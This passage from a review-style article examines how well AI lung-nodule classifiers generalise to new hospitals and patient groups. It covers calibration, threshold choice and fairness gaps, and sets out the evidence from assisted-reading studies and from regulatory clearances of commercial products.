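Hospital patients differ more, since their doctors order chest scans for many reasons, often with contrast dye and a higher dose, and many of the patients have never smoked. Dinnessen and colleagues ran the Nijmegen network on nodules that doctors at a Dutch university hospital had found by chance. Its AUC was 0.89, against 0.86 for the Brock model, a difference that chance could explain. On 47 malignant and 47 benign nodules of similar size, the network's AUC was 0.78 and the Brock model's was 0.58. All four AUCs are within 0.02 of those for the 5 to 15 mm and size-matched nodules in the European trials, although more than half of the Dutch scans used contrast.

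The Dutch team's selection criteria made the patients more like a screening group, though. The team excluded anyone with a previous cancer, more than ten nodules or advanced scarring of the lungs, and all the malignant nodules were stage I lung cancers. Hospitals see many patients with a previous cancer, whose new nodules may be metastases, and the network had little chance to learn about metastases from the NLST scans.

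*Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports much lower figures from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Besides the 130 patients described earlier, its researchers followed 301 patients whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months, 62 of whom had lung cancer. The AUC was 0.68 for the Brock model and 0.67 for Sybil, a neural network that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next one to six years from the whole chest scan. Sybil's developers trained it on the NLST.

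The choice of patients probably explains much of this. Waiting three months removes many infections, which a model could have classified easily. The radiologists also excluded nodules that looked clearly benign and large or fast-growing ones that looked clearly malignant. The median follow-up of the patients without a diagnosis was 588 days, so a few of them may still have had undetected cancers.

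### Eight models on nine groups of patients

Separate studies use different patients and definitions, so it is hard to tell which model generalizes best. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *No winners*, ran eight models on nine groups of patients and, in most groups, counted cancers found within two years. They tested the Mayo and Brock formulas and Sybil as published, and retrained several of the others on the NLST so that all predicted the same outcome. The figures below come from this preprint. The journal version, *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models* (2025), covers the same nine groups and reaches the same conclusion, that no model performed best in every group.

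| Patients | Number (with cancer) | Brock model | Sybil | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST participants with a nodule | 896 (147) | 0.79 | 0.88 | Sybil, 0.88 |
| Screening programme, centre A | 882 (24) | not tested | 0.78 | DeepLungScreening, 0.81 |
| Three scans within five years, centre A | 219 (37) | not tested | 0.67 | TDViT, 0.77 |
| Nodules found by chance, centre A | 364 (238) | 0.72 | 0.70 | DeepLungIPN, 0.86 |
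| Nodules found by chance, centre B | 117 (48) | 0.89 | 0.89 | DeepLungIPN, 0.94 |
| Nodules found by chance, 12 centres, matched by size | 131 (64) | 0.66 | 0.61 | TDViT, 0.82 |
| Nodules found by chance, centre C | 115 (57) | 0.71 | 0.76 | DeepLungIPN, 0.85 |
| Nodules that doctors biopsied, centre A | 373 (230) | 0.50 | 0.62 | Sybil, 0.62 |

The ninth group adds little because it is the NLST group plus two people. TDViT compares successive scans of the same patient. DeepLungScreening combines one scan with facts such as age and smoking history, and DeepLungIPN also uses the level of a protein in the blood. DeepLungIPN looks strongest, but its developers trained it on patients from three of its four test groups, and its scores on those three come from cross-validation. Its only external result is the 0.94 at centre B, where the Brock model and Sybil also did well.

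Sybil's drop from 0.88 in the NLST to 0.78 at another screening site is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.768 to 0.789 for the second figure, which is far too narrow for a group with 24 cancers. The interval probably measures only how precisely they estimated the average across their 1,000 repeated samples. The standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.056 and an interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.89. The drop of 0.10 is about 1.7 times its standard error, which is at most suggestive evidence of a real difference. In *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Early Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), Zhuang, Tabatabaei and colleagues report that Sybil scored 0.87 on screening scans from Duke University. The fall to 0.70 among nodules found incidentally at centre A is too large for chance to explain.

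All the models that could be tested on the biopsied nodules did badly, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.62. Doctors choose whom to biopsy partly by the nodule's size and spiculation, which are also the Brock model's main predictors. Among the patients they choose, these features no longer separate the cancers from the benign nodules, and the model does no better than guessing. Half of the patients had already had some cancer, and a quarter had never smoked. The labels came from the bronchoscopy report, so a tumour that the bronchoscopy missed may have counted as benign. Missing data kept the team from testing the models that use earlier scans or blood tests, so one of those might do better. High specificity would be most valuable in this group, because each correct benign result could spare a patient the biopsy.

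### LCP-CNN in damaged lungs

Smokers often have emphysema, in which the air sacs break down, and some patients have interstitial lung disease, which scars the lung. Both change the background against which a program judges a nodule. In *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*, Piskorski, Debic and colleagues (2025) tested LCP-CNN, a commercial network from Optellum that was also trained on the NLST. They used 422 nodules of 5 to 30 mm, 105 of them malignant, from 297 patients at a chest hospital in Heidelberg.

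| Patients | LCP-CNN | Brock model |
|---|---|---|
| All 297 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 148 who would qualify for US screening | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 136 with emphysema | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 47 with interstitial lung disease | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The AUCs barely differ between the groups, and the team concluded that lung disease had no significant effect. That is reasonable for emphysema, but the patients with scarring had only eight malignant nodules between them, so the team could have missed a considerable drop in performance. At a threshold of 5%, LCP-CNN caught all eight, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 63%.

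An earlier test of LCP-CNN on 1,397 nodules from Leeds, Nottingham and Oxford gave an AUC of 0.90, so the program has ranked nodules well in two countries other than the one its training data came from. This result and the Heidelberg one are both above the average of 0.86 that Wulaningsih and colleagues pooled from external tests of such programs. The Heidelberg nodules were fairly easy to rank by size, since the malignant ones averaged 14.9 mm and the benign ones 8.7 mm.

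At the 5% threshold, LCP-CNN had a lower specificity than the Brock model (55% against 64%), which Piskorski and colleagues took as a sign of a higher risk of overdiagnosis. The difference comes mostly from where the threshold lies. LCP-CNN sorts nodules into ten categories, and the 5% threshold falls between the fourth and the fifth. With the threshold one category higher, LCP-CNN would still catch 98 of the 105 cancers (93%) and would clear 222 of the 317 benign nodules (70%), compared with 91% and 64% for the Brock model at 5%. These figures use the same nodules to choose the higher threshold and to measure its performance, but moving it by one whole category leaves little room for fine-tuning.

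### A Brock score calculated by software

The Brock formula depends on a radiologist's description of the nodule, and radiologists disagree about size, spiculation and even the number of nodules. Software could supply these inputs instead. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk*, Long, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested qCT, a program that finds the nodules, measures them and fills in the formula. They compared its scores with the standard ones for 478 NLST participants, half of whom had lung cancer. Some of the researchers worked for Qure.ai, which makes the program.

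| Threshold | Standard score: sensitivity | Standard score: specificity | Software score: sensitivity | Software score: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 63% | 83% | 46% |
| 5% | 57% | 82% | 69% | 65% |
| 10% | 40% | 90% | 53% | 77% |

At every threshold, the software raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. At 5%, it caught 28 more of the 239 cancers and caused 40 more false alarms among the 239 people without cancer. In a screening group of 2,000 people, 100 of them with cancer, the same rates would mean about 12 more cancers caught and 318 more false alarms.

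A clinic could get a better trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms by lowering the threshold on the standard score than by switching to the software. With a threshold of 2%, the standard score caught 77% of the cancers and cleared 63% of the benign cases, while the software score at 5% caught 69% and cleared 65%. The standard score therefore found 20 more cancers, with five more false alarms. It also had a higher AUC, 0.76 compared with 0.72, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

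The extra false alarms probably come from extra nodules. The program marked 1,638 nodules, while the NLST radiologists had recorded 821. Each patient received the highest score among their nodules, which tends to rise with the number of nodules. The average score of people without cancer rose from 4.3% to 7.4%. Nobody checked whether the additional findings were real nodules that the radiologists had missed or blood vessels and lymph nodes. The program also gave 15 patients a score of zero because it found no nodule that qualified, although the trial's records listed one for each of them.

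### Calibration in a new population

Researchers check calibration by sorting nodules into groups with similar predicted risks and comparing the average prediction in each group with the share that proved malignant. If the two agree in every group, the points on a plot of one against the other lie on the diagonal.

The Nijmegen network ranked the Dutch hospital patients well but, as described earlier, greatly overestimated their risks, mostly because cancer was rarer among them. The size of the error is only a rough estimate, because Dinnessen and colleagues imitated a prevalence of 1.1% by resampling their 359 benign nodules until they had 4,406. Each benign nodule, including any unusual one, therefore appears about 12 times.

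At MD Anderson the Brock model instead underestimated risk. Of the 183 patients it gave a risk below 10%, 24 (13%) had cancer, a higher rate than it predicted for any of them. The formula comes from a group in which 5.5% of people had cancer, compared with 20.6% at MD Anderson. If the two groups differed only in prevalence, the formula's odds would need to be multiplied by about 4.5. A score of 5%, which was typical of patients without a cancer diagnosis, would become 19%, and a score of about 3% would become 13%. The difference in prevalence alone could therefore produce an error of the observed size. Sybil's scores at the same hospital were too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones, so a single correction factor can't fix them.

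Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the local risk but keeps the nodules in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Li and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a step function to the local data. It replaces each score with the proportion of cancers among nodules with similar scores, and never assigns a lower risk to a higher score. This improved the calibration of most models in the NLST, in patients with nodules found by chance, and in the biopsy group. In the two groups with only 24 and 37 cancers, calibration stayed poor or got worse, because there were too few cancers to estimate the height of each step reliably. A small hospital may therefore be unable to use this method, though it could still estimate one overall correction factor from its own prevalence.

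### One threshold, several results

Guidelines often recommend an action at a fixed risk of cancer, such as 10% in the British guidelines. The table shows the Brock model's results at fixed thresholds in the studies at Heidelberg, the Dutch hospital and MD Anderson, and in Long and colleagues' NLST patients.

| Patients | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg chest hospital | 5% | 91% | 64% |
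| NLST, half with cancer | 5% | 57% | 82% |
| NLST, half with cancer | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Dutch university hospital, 5 to 15 mm | 10% | 49% | 92% |
| MD Anderson, persistent nodules | 10% | 61% | 67% |

The same formula with the same 5% threshold caught nine in ten cancers in one group and fewer than six in ten in another. Its scores depend heavily on nodule size, which differed between the groups. In Heidelberg the average cancer measured almost 15 mm, so most cancers scored above the threshold. MD Anderson had many false alarms because 62% of its nodules without a cancer diagnosis were 10 mm or larger, while the median Dutch benign nodule measured 6.4 mm. The studies also differed in their inputs. The Dutch team left out spiculation, and the Heidelberg team treated 136 patients with unknown family history as having none.

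High thresholds can become useless in the same way. The Fleischner Society treats a risk above 65% as high, and at that level the Brock model flagged one of the 105 Heidelberg cancers, while LCP-CNN flagged 79. To catch 92% of the cancers in their NLST patients, Schroeder and colleagues had to lower the Brock threshold from the published 12% to 2%. A hospital that adopts a model therefore has to choose its threshold on local patients, and check it on others, before it can rely on the sensitivity on the product sheet.

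### Differences between groups of patients

A model's average performance over all patients can hide a group for whom it works badly. Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) evaluated the Nijmegen network, Sybil and the Brock model on 5,911 NLST scans from 3,492 people in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*. This was an internal test for the Nijmegen network and Sybil, because both were trained on other NLST data, though neither was trained on the scans it scored.

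Sybil had an AUC of 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men. With one threshold set to give 90% specificity overall, it detected 66% of the cancers in women and 53% of those in men. Smoking, work history and earlier illness did not account for the gap, and height came closest to explaining it. Three quarters of the men but only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches (173 cm), and among people of similar height the difference in AUC shrank to 0.04 and was no longer significant. Earlier studies had found no difference between the sexes in another part of the NLST or at two American hospitals, so it is unclear whether the gap would appear elsewhere.

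At its threshold for 90% specificity, the Nijmegen network detected 69% of the cancers in White participants and 39% of those in Black participants. The second figure comes from 28 scans, of which the network flagged 11, and its confidence interval runs from 23% to 59%. The AUCs were 0.89 and 0.82, a difference that could be due to chance, and at a lower threshold the sensitivities were 90% and 82%. There is some evidence of a difference, but it is weak, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. Black people made up 3% of the NLST group. Gaur and colleagues point out that the trial's entry requirement of 30 pack-years would have excluded most Black Americans with lung cancer, who tend to have smoked less. There were too few participants from other minorities to analyse.

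The Brock model ranked nodules about equally well in both sexes, with an AUC of 0.78 for women and 0.79 for men. But the formula multiplies a woman's odds of cancer by about 1.8, while the cancer rate in this group was 10% for both sexes, so any single threshold flags more women. At the threshold for 90% overall sensitivity, specificity was 37% for women and 50% for men.

All three models also raised more false alarms among people who had not finished high school. At 90% overall sensitivity, the Nijmegen network flagged 45% of the benign scans in this group, compared with 33% among people who had finished. Those who had not finished were older, had smoked more and had larger nodules. Age and nodule size explained the gap in false alarms for the Brock model but not for the two networks.

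Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The team compared AUCs for seven characteristics and three models, so about one of the 21 comparisons should have a p-value below the usual 5% level by chance. Three had p-values of 0.1% or lower, which is more than chance would produce. But many people contributed more than one scan, and a test that treats the scans as independent makes differences look more certain than they are.

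### What lowers the scores

Differences in patient mix seem to be the largest cause of the drop in performance. In *A strategy to reduce the false-positive rate after low-dose computed tomography*, Chinese researchers fitted a risk formula to 5,165 people with suspicious nodules from a screening programme, 149 of whom had cancer. The AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.75 when they tested the formula on 1,815 patients from Beijing and Shandong, 800 of whom had cancer. The rise in prevalence from 3% to 44% suggests that the second group had already been through some selection, like patients at a biopsy clinic, though a change in prevalence can't lower an AUC by itself.

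The effect of scanners is harder to isolate, because a new hospital usually has both different scanners and different patients. Zhuang and colleagues cite evidence that Sybil's scores shift with slice thickness and with the software that reconstructs the image. They measured an AUC of 0.66 for Sybil and 0.68 for the Nijmegen network on the LUNGx scans, and attributed these results to the change from low-dose scans to diagnostic scans with contrast. Size matching is at least as likely an explanation. The LUNGx organisers matched their nodules by size, and on size-matched nodules the Nijmegen network scores only 0.78 or 0.79 even in favourable settings. The remaining gap of 0.1 between that and its LUNGx score is less than twice the standard error for the 70 LUNGx patients. Contrast had little effect at MD Anderson, where Sybil's AUC was 0.69 without it and 0.65 with it.

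In Li and colleagues' NLST group, Sybil's AUC also varied by cancer type, at 0.90 for non-small-cell cancers and 0.73 for small-cell cancers. Small-cell cancers grow fast and may not have been visible as nodules when the scan was made. Only 18 patients had small-cell cancer, so the 0.73 is imprecise.

More training data from the same source may not help with any of this. Zhuang and colleagues trained a model on about 2,000 cases from the NLST and LIDC-IDRI, compared with roughly 10,000 for the Nijmegen network and 15,000 for Sybil. They started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match photographs with captions, and adjusted 0.4% of its parameters. During training, the model learned to match images of each nodule with sentences describing features radiologists had noted, such as its margin and its contact with the lining of the lung. Once trained, it needs only the scan.

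| Test patients | Number (with cancer) | Sybil | Zhuang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke screening | 1,120 (63) | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| LUNGx | 70 (35) | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| UCLA, patients who had never smoked | 51 (28) | 0.73 | 0.77 |

When the team trained the same kind of model without the descriptions, the average AUC on the Duke scans fell from 0.88 to 0.81, so the radiologists' notes seem to have made up for some of the missing data. The two hospital groups are too small to rank the models. On the Duke scans, the new model did worse than Sybil on a measure that gives more weight to false alarms among the flagged patients (0.39 against 0.43), but it kept up with models that had five to seven times as many cases.

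In RSNA's *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, Li argues that one external data set is not enough and that developers should test across several institutions and clinical settings. He also recommends adjusting models on local patients and using image harmonisation to reduce differences between scanners. Local training brought only a small improvement at MD Anderson, where researchers fitted five new models to 70% of their 301 patients, using the same inputs as the Brock model. The best reached an AUC of 0.73 on the other 30%, compared with 0.68 for the Brock model on all 301. The improvement may be partly luck, because the best model's confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.86 and the team chose it by its score on those same test patients.

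## Radiologists using the software, and prospective studies

External tests measure the software's accuracy on its own, but in hospitals radiologists use it as they read scans. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, counts more than ten nodule products with a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. All of them are cleared only as an aid to the radiologist, who reads the scan, sees the software's result and decides what happens next. The patient therefore depends on the combined accuracy of the radiologist and the software, which can be better or worse than that of either alone.

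Suppose a radiologist and a classifier each correctly clear 60 of 100 benign nodules, but the classifier clears 15 that the radiologist flagged and flags 15 that the radiologist cleared. A radiologist who always adopts the classifier's answer still clears 60. One who adopts it only when it is right clears 75, and one who adopts it only when it is wrong clears 45. The classifier's specificity is 60% in all three cases.

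### The same doctors with and without the software

In an assisted-reading study, which researchers call a multi-reader multi-case study, a group of doctors judges the same scans with and without the software. Each doctor serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The analysis has to allow for some doctors gaining more than others and some scans being harder. Twelve doctors reading 300 scans make 3,600 judgements, but these carry much less information than 3,600 independent ones.

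In *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT*, Kim, Oke and colleagues (2022) tested Optellum's LCP-CNN with six radiologists and six lung physicians, who judged 300 nodules of 5 to 30 mm, half of them malignant. They estimated each nodule's risk of cancer and recommended a next step, then saw the program's score from 1 to 10 and could revise both answers. Their average AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.89, and all 12 doctors improved.

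The team also measured sensitivity and specificity at two thresholds from American guidelines, which recommend follow-up scans below a 5% risk and allow doctors to consider surgery above 65%. At 5%, the average doctor flagged about six more of the 150 cancers and cleared about seven more of the 150 benign nodules. At 65%, the average doctor flagged 16 more cancers and cleared four more benign nodules. Sensitivity and specificity both rose, so the score helped doctors tell cancers from benign nodules instead of just moving the doctors along the ROC curve. Among 2,000 nodules, 100 of them cancerous, the gains at the 5% threshold would mean four more cancers flagged and about 90 fewer false alarms, though almost 1,100 false alarms would remain.

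Several features of the study make the size of the gain uncertain. The doctors saw only the images, without the patient's age or smoking history, and would probably have done better unaided with these. They knew that cancer was more common than usual in the set, which may have raised all their risk estimates. They revised their answers immediately, which gave them a second look at each scan. That may help even without a score, but they may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given. Optellum funded the study, and its authors included an Optellum employee, though colleagues without ties to the company analysed the data.

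*Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), by a group mostly from Google, avoided the immediate second look by leaving a month between the two readings. It tested a program that finds suspicious spots itself and rates both the whole scan and up to three of the spots. Six American radiologists read the scans of 330 patients, 124 with cancer, and six Japanese radiologists read those of 297 patients, 17 with cancer. Each radiologist used the program on half the cases in the first reading and on the other half in the second.

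Specificity rose by 5.5 points in the American study and 6.7 points in the Japanese one. The average radiologist raised about 11 fewer false alarms among 206 American patients without cancer and 19 fewer among 280 Japanese ones. Sensitivity hardly changed in either country, though the Japanese study included only 17 cancers and may have missed a real loss.

The newest study of this kind is RELIVE, which Voyton, Siot and colleagues describe in *AI-Assistance Improving Lung Nodule Risk Assessment in Lung Cancer Screening*, an abstract from a March 2026 congress. Median Technologies funded the study to test its own product, eyonis LCS. Sixteen American radiologists worked in four groups of four, and each group read scans from 120 patients twice, at least 28 days apart. A third of the 480 patients had cancer. The AUC rose from 0.828 to 0.843, and specificity rose by about five points.

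| Study | What counts as positive | Sensitivity without and with software | Specificity without and with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Risk of 5% or more | 94.1%, 97.9% | 37.4%, 42.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Risk above 65% | 52.6%, 63.1% | 87.3%, 89.9% |
| Kiraly and colleagues, US | Lung-RADS 3 or higher | 67.3%, 67.5% | 57%, 63% |
| Kiraly and colleagues, Japan | Sendai score B or higher | 98%, 100% | 23%, 30% |
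| Voyton and colleagues | Not stated | Not reported | 64.8%, 70.0% |

The RELIVE gain in specificity is hard to interpret without a sensitivity. In the two-curve model, an AUC that rises from 0.828 to 0.843 would add only about three points of specificity at constant sensitivity. The other two points would come from radiologists applying a stricter standard, which would lower sensitivity by about 1.5 points. These figures are only estimates.

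The absolute values in the table mostly reflect the choice of cases. Kiraly and colleagues chose cancers that had looked harmless and benign nodules that had looked worrying. When they reweighted the American trial scans to match the full NLST population, the software raised radiologists' specificity from 83% to 86%. This gain of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 before reweighting, means about 65 fewer false alarms among 1,900 people without cancer.

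### How much of the advice doctors use

In the American half of Google's study, the program alone had an AUC of 0.75, while the radiologists scored 0.70 without it and 0.72 with it, closing less than half of the gap. The Japanese radiologists started at 0.93, above the program's 0.88, and reached 0.96 with it, a gain that could be due to chance. A program weaker than its users can still help them if it makes different mistakes, but this study is too small to show that this one helped.

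Trust may explain some of the difference between readers. Santos, Santos and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the influence of human factors towards a new AI-CADe/x system*, surveyed 12 radiologists who had read 240 cases with and without a program that finds nodules and scores their risk. The radiologists trusted the detection more than the risk score. The five who said they considered a suggestion even when it contradicted their first impression gained about twice as much as the other seven (6.3% against 3.0%). This result is only suggestive because the study had few readers and their attitudes were self-reported.

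A score also seems to increase doctors' agreement about a nodule's risk more than their agreement about what to do next. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the score, kappa rose from 0.35 to 0.58 for the risk category, but only from 0.44 to 0.52 for the recommended next step, such as a biopsy or waiting.

The software does not replace experience either. One British study gave a nodule detection program to two radiographers (the staff who operate the scanners) who had never reported chest CTs. They correctly identified 71% of the people with nodules that needed action and 92% of those without. Experienced radiologists working without the program identified 91% and 97%, respectively.

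### Software that finds more nodules

*Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a 2024 review in *Thorax* by Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, covers 11 studies of six commercial programs, with 19,770 people in lung screening. These programs find and measure nodules but do not judge malignancy from a nodule's appearance. They still affect how many people get a false alarm, because screening guidelines base follow-up mainly on nodule size.

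With the software, radiologists' sensitivity for malignant nodules rose by 3 to 15 percentage points, and their specificity fell by 6 to 8 points. For nodules that needed action, whether malignant or not, sensitivity rose by 5 to 20 points and specificity fell by 3 to 7. Reading was also faster, and in one study the median time per scan dropped from 160 to 86 seconds.

Geppert and colleagues applied the results for malignant nodules to a million people screened, of whom 0.5%, or 5,000, have cancer. A gain of 3 to 15 percentage points in sensitivity would find 150 to 750 more cancers. Among the 995,000 people without cancer, a loss of 6 to 8 points in specificity would send 59,700 to 79,600 more people for follow-up they don't need.

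The ends of these ranges come from two studies. In the one with the smaller gain in sensitivity, specificity fell by 8 points, which gives about 530 extra false alarms per extra cancer found. The other study had about 80 per extra cancer. Most of the extra follow-up would be another low-dose scan. If one missed cancer is as bad as about 100 false alarms, as high sensitivity implied in the earlier calculation, the second program would be worth using and the first would not.

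The evidence for both is weak. Geppert and colleagues rated all 11 studies at high risk of bias and noted that radiologists behave differently in test sessions than at work. Only one study compared routine readings before and after hospitals introduced the software. It included 1,821 people from the Korean screening programme before the change and 4,666 after, nearly all of them men. Since the people and some of the radiologists differed between the two periods, the software may not have caused the whole change.

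Software that judges malignancy seems to affect specificity differently from software that detects nodules. Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, reviewed 17 assisted-reading studies. Thirteen tested detection, and specificity fell in most of those that reported it. Only four tested malignancy prediction, and three of these reported both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity rose in all three, by 2.6 to 42 points, while sensitivity rose in two and fell by 5 points in the third. A likely reason is that a detector mostly adds findings for the radiologist to consider, while a classifier can also give a reason to dismiss one. A product with both functions has both effects, and which one is larger will depend on the product.

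### What hospitals can buy

The most complete overview of the European market is *Commercially available AI products for CT-based lung cancer screening*, another abstract from the March 2026 congress, by Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues. They found 16 CE-marked products from 16 companies. Fourteen detect and measure nodules, and 12 track growth. Nine estimate the risk of malignancy, five of them using only the Brock model and four using their own score.

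Six of the 16 products had no peer-reviewed studies. The other ten had 60 in total, 45% of which were independent of the manufacturer. Seven in ten studies measured the accuracy of the software alone, and a quarter examined its effect on doctors' diagnostic decisions. The team relied partly on what companies reported about their own products.

Two programs can give different advice about the same scan. HANSE, a screening trial in northern Germany, used Coreline's Aview program to help its radiologists. For *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization*, Kondrashova, Klimeš and colleagues (2024) later ran a Siemens prototype on 946 of the trial's scans. The two programs gave different Lung-RADS categories, which set when a person should have the next scan, to 38% of participants.

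Most of the errors in the higher categories came from measurement. Aview measures a nodule between the centres of its outermost voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan), while the Siemens program measures to their outer edges. For nodules that both programs found, the median volume was 36 mm³ with Aview and 59 mm³ with the Siemens program. A difference this large can move a nodule across a Lung-RADS size limit, such as 113 mm³, the volume of a 6 mm sphere.

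Aview also agreed with the trial's final reading more often than the prototype did, for 75% of participants compared with 55%. But the radiologists had produced that reading with Aview's help, so the comparison favours Aview. The 38% disagreement between the programs doesn't depend on the final reading, but it does not show which program is more accurate, because the study did not compare their results with cancer diagnoses.

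In *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment*, Tokur, von Stackelberg and colleagues (2026) in Heidelberg compared two products' malignancy assessments with Lung-RADS categories based on radiologists' reports. They used 374 hospital patients, 189 of them with a malignant nodule. Optellum's risk score had an AUC of 0.89. The Lung-RADS categories that Aview assigned had an AUC of 0.77, about the same as the 0.76 for the categories based on the radiologists' reports.

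At the thresholds the team chose, Optellum had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 89%, while Aview had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 49%. Most of this 40-point difference in specificity comes from the choice of thresholds. In the two-curve model, a classifier with an AUC of 0.89 has a specificity of about 54% at 95% sensitivity, only about five points above Aview's.

Optellum's AUC fell to 0.74 and Aview's to 0.59 when the team counted only nodules with a tissue diagnosis, which included all the malignant nodules but only 40 of the 185 benign ones. These lower figures better indicate whether a program could prevent biopsies.

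### The evidence behind American clearances

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most such software through its 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Innolitics, a consultancy for medical-device software, has summarised clearance data from assisted-reading studies of three nodule classifiers. All three studies compare AUCs, and each supported the manufacturer's own application.

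Innolitics' *Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic, Optellum software, Optellum platform* lists 300 patients, half with malignant nodules, and 12 readers, whose AUC rose by 6.85 points out of 100 with the software. These figures match those of Kim and colleagues so closely that the clearance and the journal article are probably based on the same study. The product is meant for nodules that doctors find by chance, but 95% of its training data came from screening.

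The FDA cleared RevealDx's RevealAI-Lung on January 30, 2026. Ten radiologists read 108 cases from four American and Canadian sites, according to Innolitics' *K251769* (2026). Their AUC was 0.538 without the program and 0.719 with it. An AUC of 0.538 is barely better than guessing, and the radiologists in LUNA25 averaged about 0.7 on nodules matched by size, so the 108 cases must have been unusually hard to judge by eye. On such cases, readers gain a lot simply by following the program's score.

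The third product is eyonis LCS, cleared in February 2026. Innolitics' *Median LCS (internal name) / eyonis LCS (trade name) (1.0)* reports an AUC gain of 0.016 in the RELIVE study, with a confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.029. RevealAI-Lung's gain was more than ten times as large, but the two gains don't show which program is better because the studies used different patients, and their readers started from very different levels.

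Median publicizes different figures. AuntMinnie's *Median secures U.S. FDA clearance for eyonis lung cancer screening software* quotes the company's sensitivity of 93.3%, specificity of 92.4%, negative predictive value of 99.9% and false-positive rate of one per 1,000 exams. The last figure contradicts the specificity, which implies 76 false positives per 1,000 people without cancer. One per 1,000 fits the negative predictive value, which implies that about one in 1,000 people with a negative result has cancer.

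The 99.9% negative predictive value requires a cancer prevalence of about 1.4%, at which calling everyone healthy would be right 98.6% of the time. In the company's test of the software alone, 342 of 1,147 patients had cancer, and at that prevalence the same sensitivity and specificity would give a negative predictive value of about 97%. The advertised specificity also doesn't apply to radiologists using the program, who had a specificity of 70% in RELIVE. The product also received a CE mark in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Median gets CE marking for lung cancer screening software* repeats the advertised sensitivity and specificity.

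*Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for judging nodules without size and growth rules. Median employs 13 of the paper's 15 authors. Their system finds nodules and scores them in one step. Its AUC was 0.98 on 2,159 NLST patients, from the same trial as its training data, and 0.945 on 273 patients from elsewhere. Within the second group, the AUC was 0.969 for the American patients and 0.874 for the European ones, who all had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

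The argument for dropping size rules depends on results for small nodules, and those results come from few cases. The NLST test set contained 19 malignant nodules under 10 mm, and the system missed four at its chosen threshold. It would have correctly cleared six of nine small benign nodules that had led to an invasive procedure. The software was tested alone on old scans, so these results don't show that doctors would have cancelled the six procedures.

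### Prospective studies and randomised trials

A prospective study sets its rules first and then follows patients as they arrive, so doctors act on the software's output and researchers can see what happens to the patients. Few such studies exist. About 7% of the 60 studies in the European product survey (roughly four) were prospective, and none reported outcomes for patients or society. Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* describes a newer prospective trial, in which radiologists found significantly more suspicious nodules with a program's help during routine screening. The program detects nodules but doesn't classify them, so the trial can't show whether a classifier spares anyone a biopsy.

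The evidence for classifiers is mostly retrospective. When Kim and colleagues published their study in 2022, senior author Anil Vachani said in an RSNA press release that the next step was prospective trials in real practice, which the team was designing. Four years later, Ye and colleagues wrote that the promising results for such programs still came primarily from retrospective studies. They argue that a classifier should have to add something useful to the Brock model and existing guidelines.

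No published randomised trial appears to have measured whether a nodule classifier reduces biopsies of benign nodules or delays the diagnosis of cancers. The nearest substitute is simulation, as in a study cited by Ewals and colleagues that moved patients up or down the Lung-RADS scale according to a program's malignancy score and estimated a saving of $72 per person screened. The simulation assumes that doctors would follow the changed category, but the assisted-reading studies give reason to doubt this.

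A trial would have to be large because cancers are scarce. Suppose doctors working alone send 94% of cancers for prompt follow-up, and the trial must rule out a fall of more than five points when they use the software. By the usual formula, the trial would need about 280 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of success if the software does no harm. At a prevalence of 5%, that is 5,600 nodules per group, or more than 11,000 in all. The researchers would also have to follow the benign nodules for two years to be sure of the diagnosis.

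By then the manufacturer may have replaced the program. Among the studies of Aview described here, one in Geppert and colleagues' review used version 1.0.34, the Heidelberg team used 1.1.46.11, and HANSE used 2.5. A result for one version may not hold for the next, and manufacturers can choose the data they use to test each one.

German radiologists and imaging scientists propose a partial remedy in *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung* (Hahn, May and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on quality control for lung-screening software. A 2024 regulation requires German screening centres to use such software. They want programs tested repeatedly, as products change, on an independent reference set of real screening scans and artificial nodules of exactly known size. These tests could show within days whether an update had made a program less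 accurate. Researchers would still need new readings by doctors to learn whether the update had changed the doctors' decisions.

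## What systematic reviews find, and how results are reported

Most studies of nodule classifiers include too few cancers to measure sensitivity precisely, so reviewers combine studies. A systematic review collects every study that meets criteria set in advance, and a meta-analysis pools their results into an average, usually giving more weight to larger studies. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a flaw that most of the studies share.

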